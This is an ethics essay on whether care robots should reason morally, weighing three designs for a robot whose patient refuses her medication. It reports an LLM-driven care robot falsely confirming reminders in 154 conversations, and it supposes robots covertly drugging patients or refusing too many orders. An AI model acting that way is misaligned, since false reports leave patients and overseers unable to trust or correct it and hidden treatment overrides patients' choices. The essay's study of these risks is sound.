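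Some philosophers think designers should not try to build robots that make such judgements. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define an artificial moral agent as one that reasons, without human input at the time, about moral questions that go beyond safety. They examine the usual reasons for building such agents and find them all inadequate.

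Their most useful distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can do harm, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the AI Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. To keep robots from hurting people, they say, designers can use guards and sensors, as they do with lawnmowers and lifts, and can also keep a machine out of places where its mistakes would be dangerous.

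Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that a robot would know what to do. If an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether a good robot would fetch it. A robot could be a better moral reasoner than people only if there were some standard of moral truth to judge it by, and people who left moral decisions to it might lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

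Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is sometimes not enough. For example, a robot concerned only with safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes her medicine, even when she refuses. To do better, it has to take her autonomy into account. They would have the robot fetch the wine in most cases, because people do not normally override each other's choices for the sake of perfect health. A robot, like a person, still has to choose when people disagree about what is right.

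They think only some machines need moral reasoning. In their view, a robot may need it when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must choose between the safety of different people, or when safety conflicts with another value. There must also be a reason not to leave the judgement to a human, such as that doing so would be impossible or too slow. A self-driving car about to crash easily meets this condition.

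Formosa and Ryan are right that a designer who thinks only about safety will treat the woman badly. But that doesn't mean her robot must weigh her autonomy itself. A designer can do the reasoning in advance and build a robot that takes the tablet away when she says no. Formosa and Ryan would call that robot an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount without any concept of honesty. A refused tablet also doesn't usually meet their second condition, because there is time to ask somebody. Even their example of a robot that weighs autonomy, the Andersons' EthEl, only decides whether to notify an overseer.

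Giving the robot more freedom to reason also carries a risk. A robot that can weigh honesty against health may sometimes conclude that it should deceive a patient, for example by hiding a tablet in her soup. Formosa and Ryan mention that a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, and that this could make such robots less trustworthy.

Even if the robot does no moral reasoning, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose, somebody still has to answer the moral question of what it should do about the fourth glass of wine. A robot that always refuses to serve it has an ethical policy, whether or not it can reason about one.

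### Three designs for the refused tablet

Suppose the woman understands what the tablet does and refuses it. A designer could build her robot in one of three ways. It could weigh her refusal against the likely harm and use force if the harm is great enough. It could refer the decision to a named person, such as a nurse, and do what that person says. Or it could follow a fixed rule never to give anyone medicine by force or in secret, whatever it calculates and whoever orders it to. The table shows how each design would handle three difficult situations.

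| Situation | The robot decides | A named nurse decides | A fixed rule forbids force |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an emergency | It acts at once on its own estimate of her condition | It waits for an answer that may come too late | It offers help, calls an ambulance and stays with her |
| Nobody answers | It carries on, because it did not need an answer | It follows whatever default the designer chose | It leaves the tablet untaken |
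| She wants her refusal kept private | It need not tell anyone, but it has to know a lot about her | The nurse finds out | Nobody finds out, unless another rule requires a report |

A robot can respond to many emergencies without overriding a refusal. If the woman has a stroke a month after refusing the tablet, the robot can call an ambulance without going against her decision, because refusing the tablet did not mean refusing emergency care.

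A harder case is a man with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen so low that he is confused. He pushes away a sugary drink, though he may pass out within minutes. His refusal is not competent, and a robot that overrode it and made him drink might save him, but it might also choke him.

The larger problem is that the robot would also use this power on people who were not confused. Suppose, with invented figures, that one refusal in a thousand is an emergency like this, and that the robot recognises 95% of them but also mistakes 2% of ordinary refusals for one. In 100,000 refusals it would rightly use force on 95 people and wrongly on 1,998, about 21 times as many. When real emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate robot will mostly use force on the wrong people.

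The robot's estimate of what is best may also leave out what the patient cares about. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, without regard to its quality. A medication robot that ranked treatments this way would give no weight to the woman's clear mornings.

The fixed rule avoids these errors, but someone like the diabetic man may die when force would have saved him. Such deaths are more likely where ambulances are slow to arrive, so the case for the rule is weaker in a remote farmhouse than in a hospital. The rule should cover only treatment, because a ban on all force would stop the robot from pulling someone out of the way of a car she had not noticed.

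A robot that refers the decision to a nurse needs instructions for when the nurse does not answer the phone. If it uses force after ten minutes of silence, it is making the decision itself, so silence should never count as permission. The robot should presume that the woman can decide, as *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* does for the users of ROB-IN, a home care robot. It can then leave the tablet untaken and, if it has reason to think she is confused, try to reach a second named person.

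Somebody also has to check that the robot made the call. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024) tested whether a care robot that ran on a language model misled users. When people asked it to remind them about medication, it confirmed that it had set the reminder in all 154 conversations that finished without a fault. A robot's assurance that it has told the nurse is poor evidence that the nurse knows. A safer system would record her reply and alert her deputy if none came.

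Referring a refusal to a nurse seems to fit what nurses want. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses said that robots should not act alone on medication and that whoever makes a decision must be accountable for it. One asked, "If we make a wrong decision, who will be responsible for it?"

But a named human can also be wrong. If the nurse says "make her take it" and the robot obeys, the woman is in the same position as the patient in the Finnish story. The people in those experiments mostly preferred a robot that disobeyed. So a robot that refers decisions to a human still needs a limit on which orders it will follow.

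A general instruction to refuse harmful orders is difficult to get right. In simulations for *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that followed every order behaved unsafely 70.2% of the time. A simple rule against risky orders reduced this to 25.8%, and 91% of the robot's refusals were justified. A robot trained by trial and error behaved unsafely only 0.5% of the time, but it refused almost twice as often as the robot with the simple rule, and only 78% of its refusals were justified. A ban on forced or hidden medication is much narrower, because the robot would only have to recognise what it was being ordered to do, not estimate how risky it was.

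If the woman does not want anyone to know that she refused, referral also wrongs her by violating her privacy, even if the nurse respects her decision. The first design seems better here because the robot can keep the refusal to itself. But to judge her reasons, it must collect information about her health, moods and conversations, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that hackers or other companies may get hold of what a home robot records. The fixed rule requires the least information, but it does not guarantee privacy, because a robot that may not use force could still report every refusal to her son.

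A designer could reduce the harm by asking her beforehand whom the robot may contact and about what. The message could say "please ring her" without mentioning the tablet. If she is well informed and the risk is only to herself, the robot should not need to contact anybody. If she collapses, it should tell the ambulance crew whatever they need to treat her, which may include the missed tablets. The decision is harder when she seems confused and also says not to tell anyone. Her earlier instructions are then the best guide. If she left none, a brief call to one person is a smaller wrong than forcing her or ignoring signs that she is ill.

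The best arrangement seems to combine a fixed ban on forced and hidden medication with referral when the robot doubts that the person understands. The robot would still have to judge when to call for help and whether to offer the tablet again. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), which simulates a robot's choices after a missed dose, includes a second reminder that leaves the resident free to say no. If someone ever has to treat the diabetic man against his will, a paramedic can do it, and he can ask her afterwards why she did.
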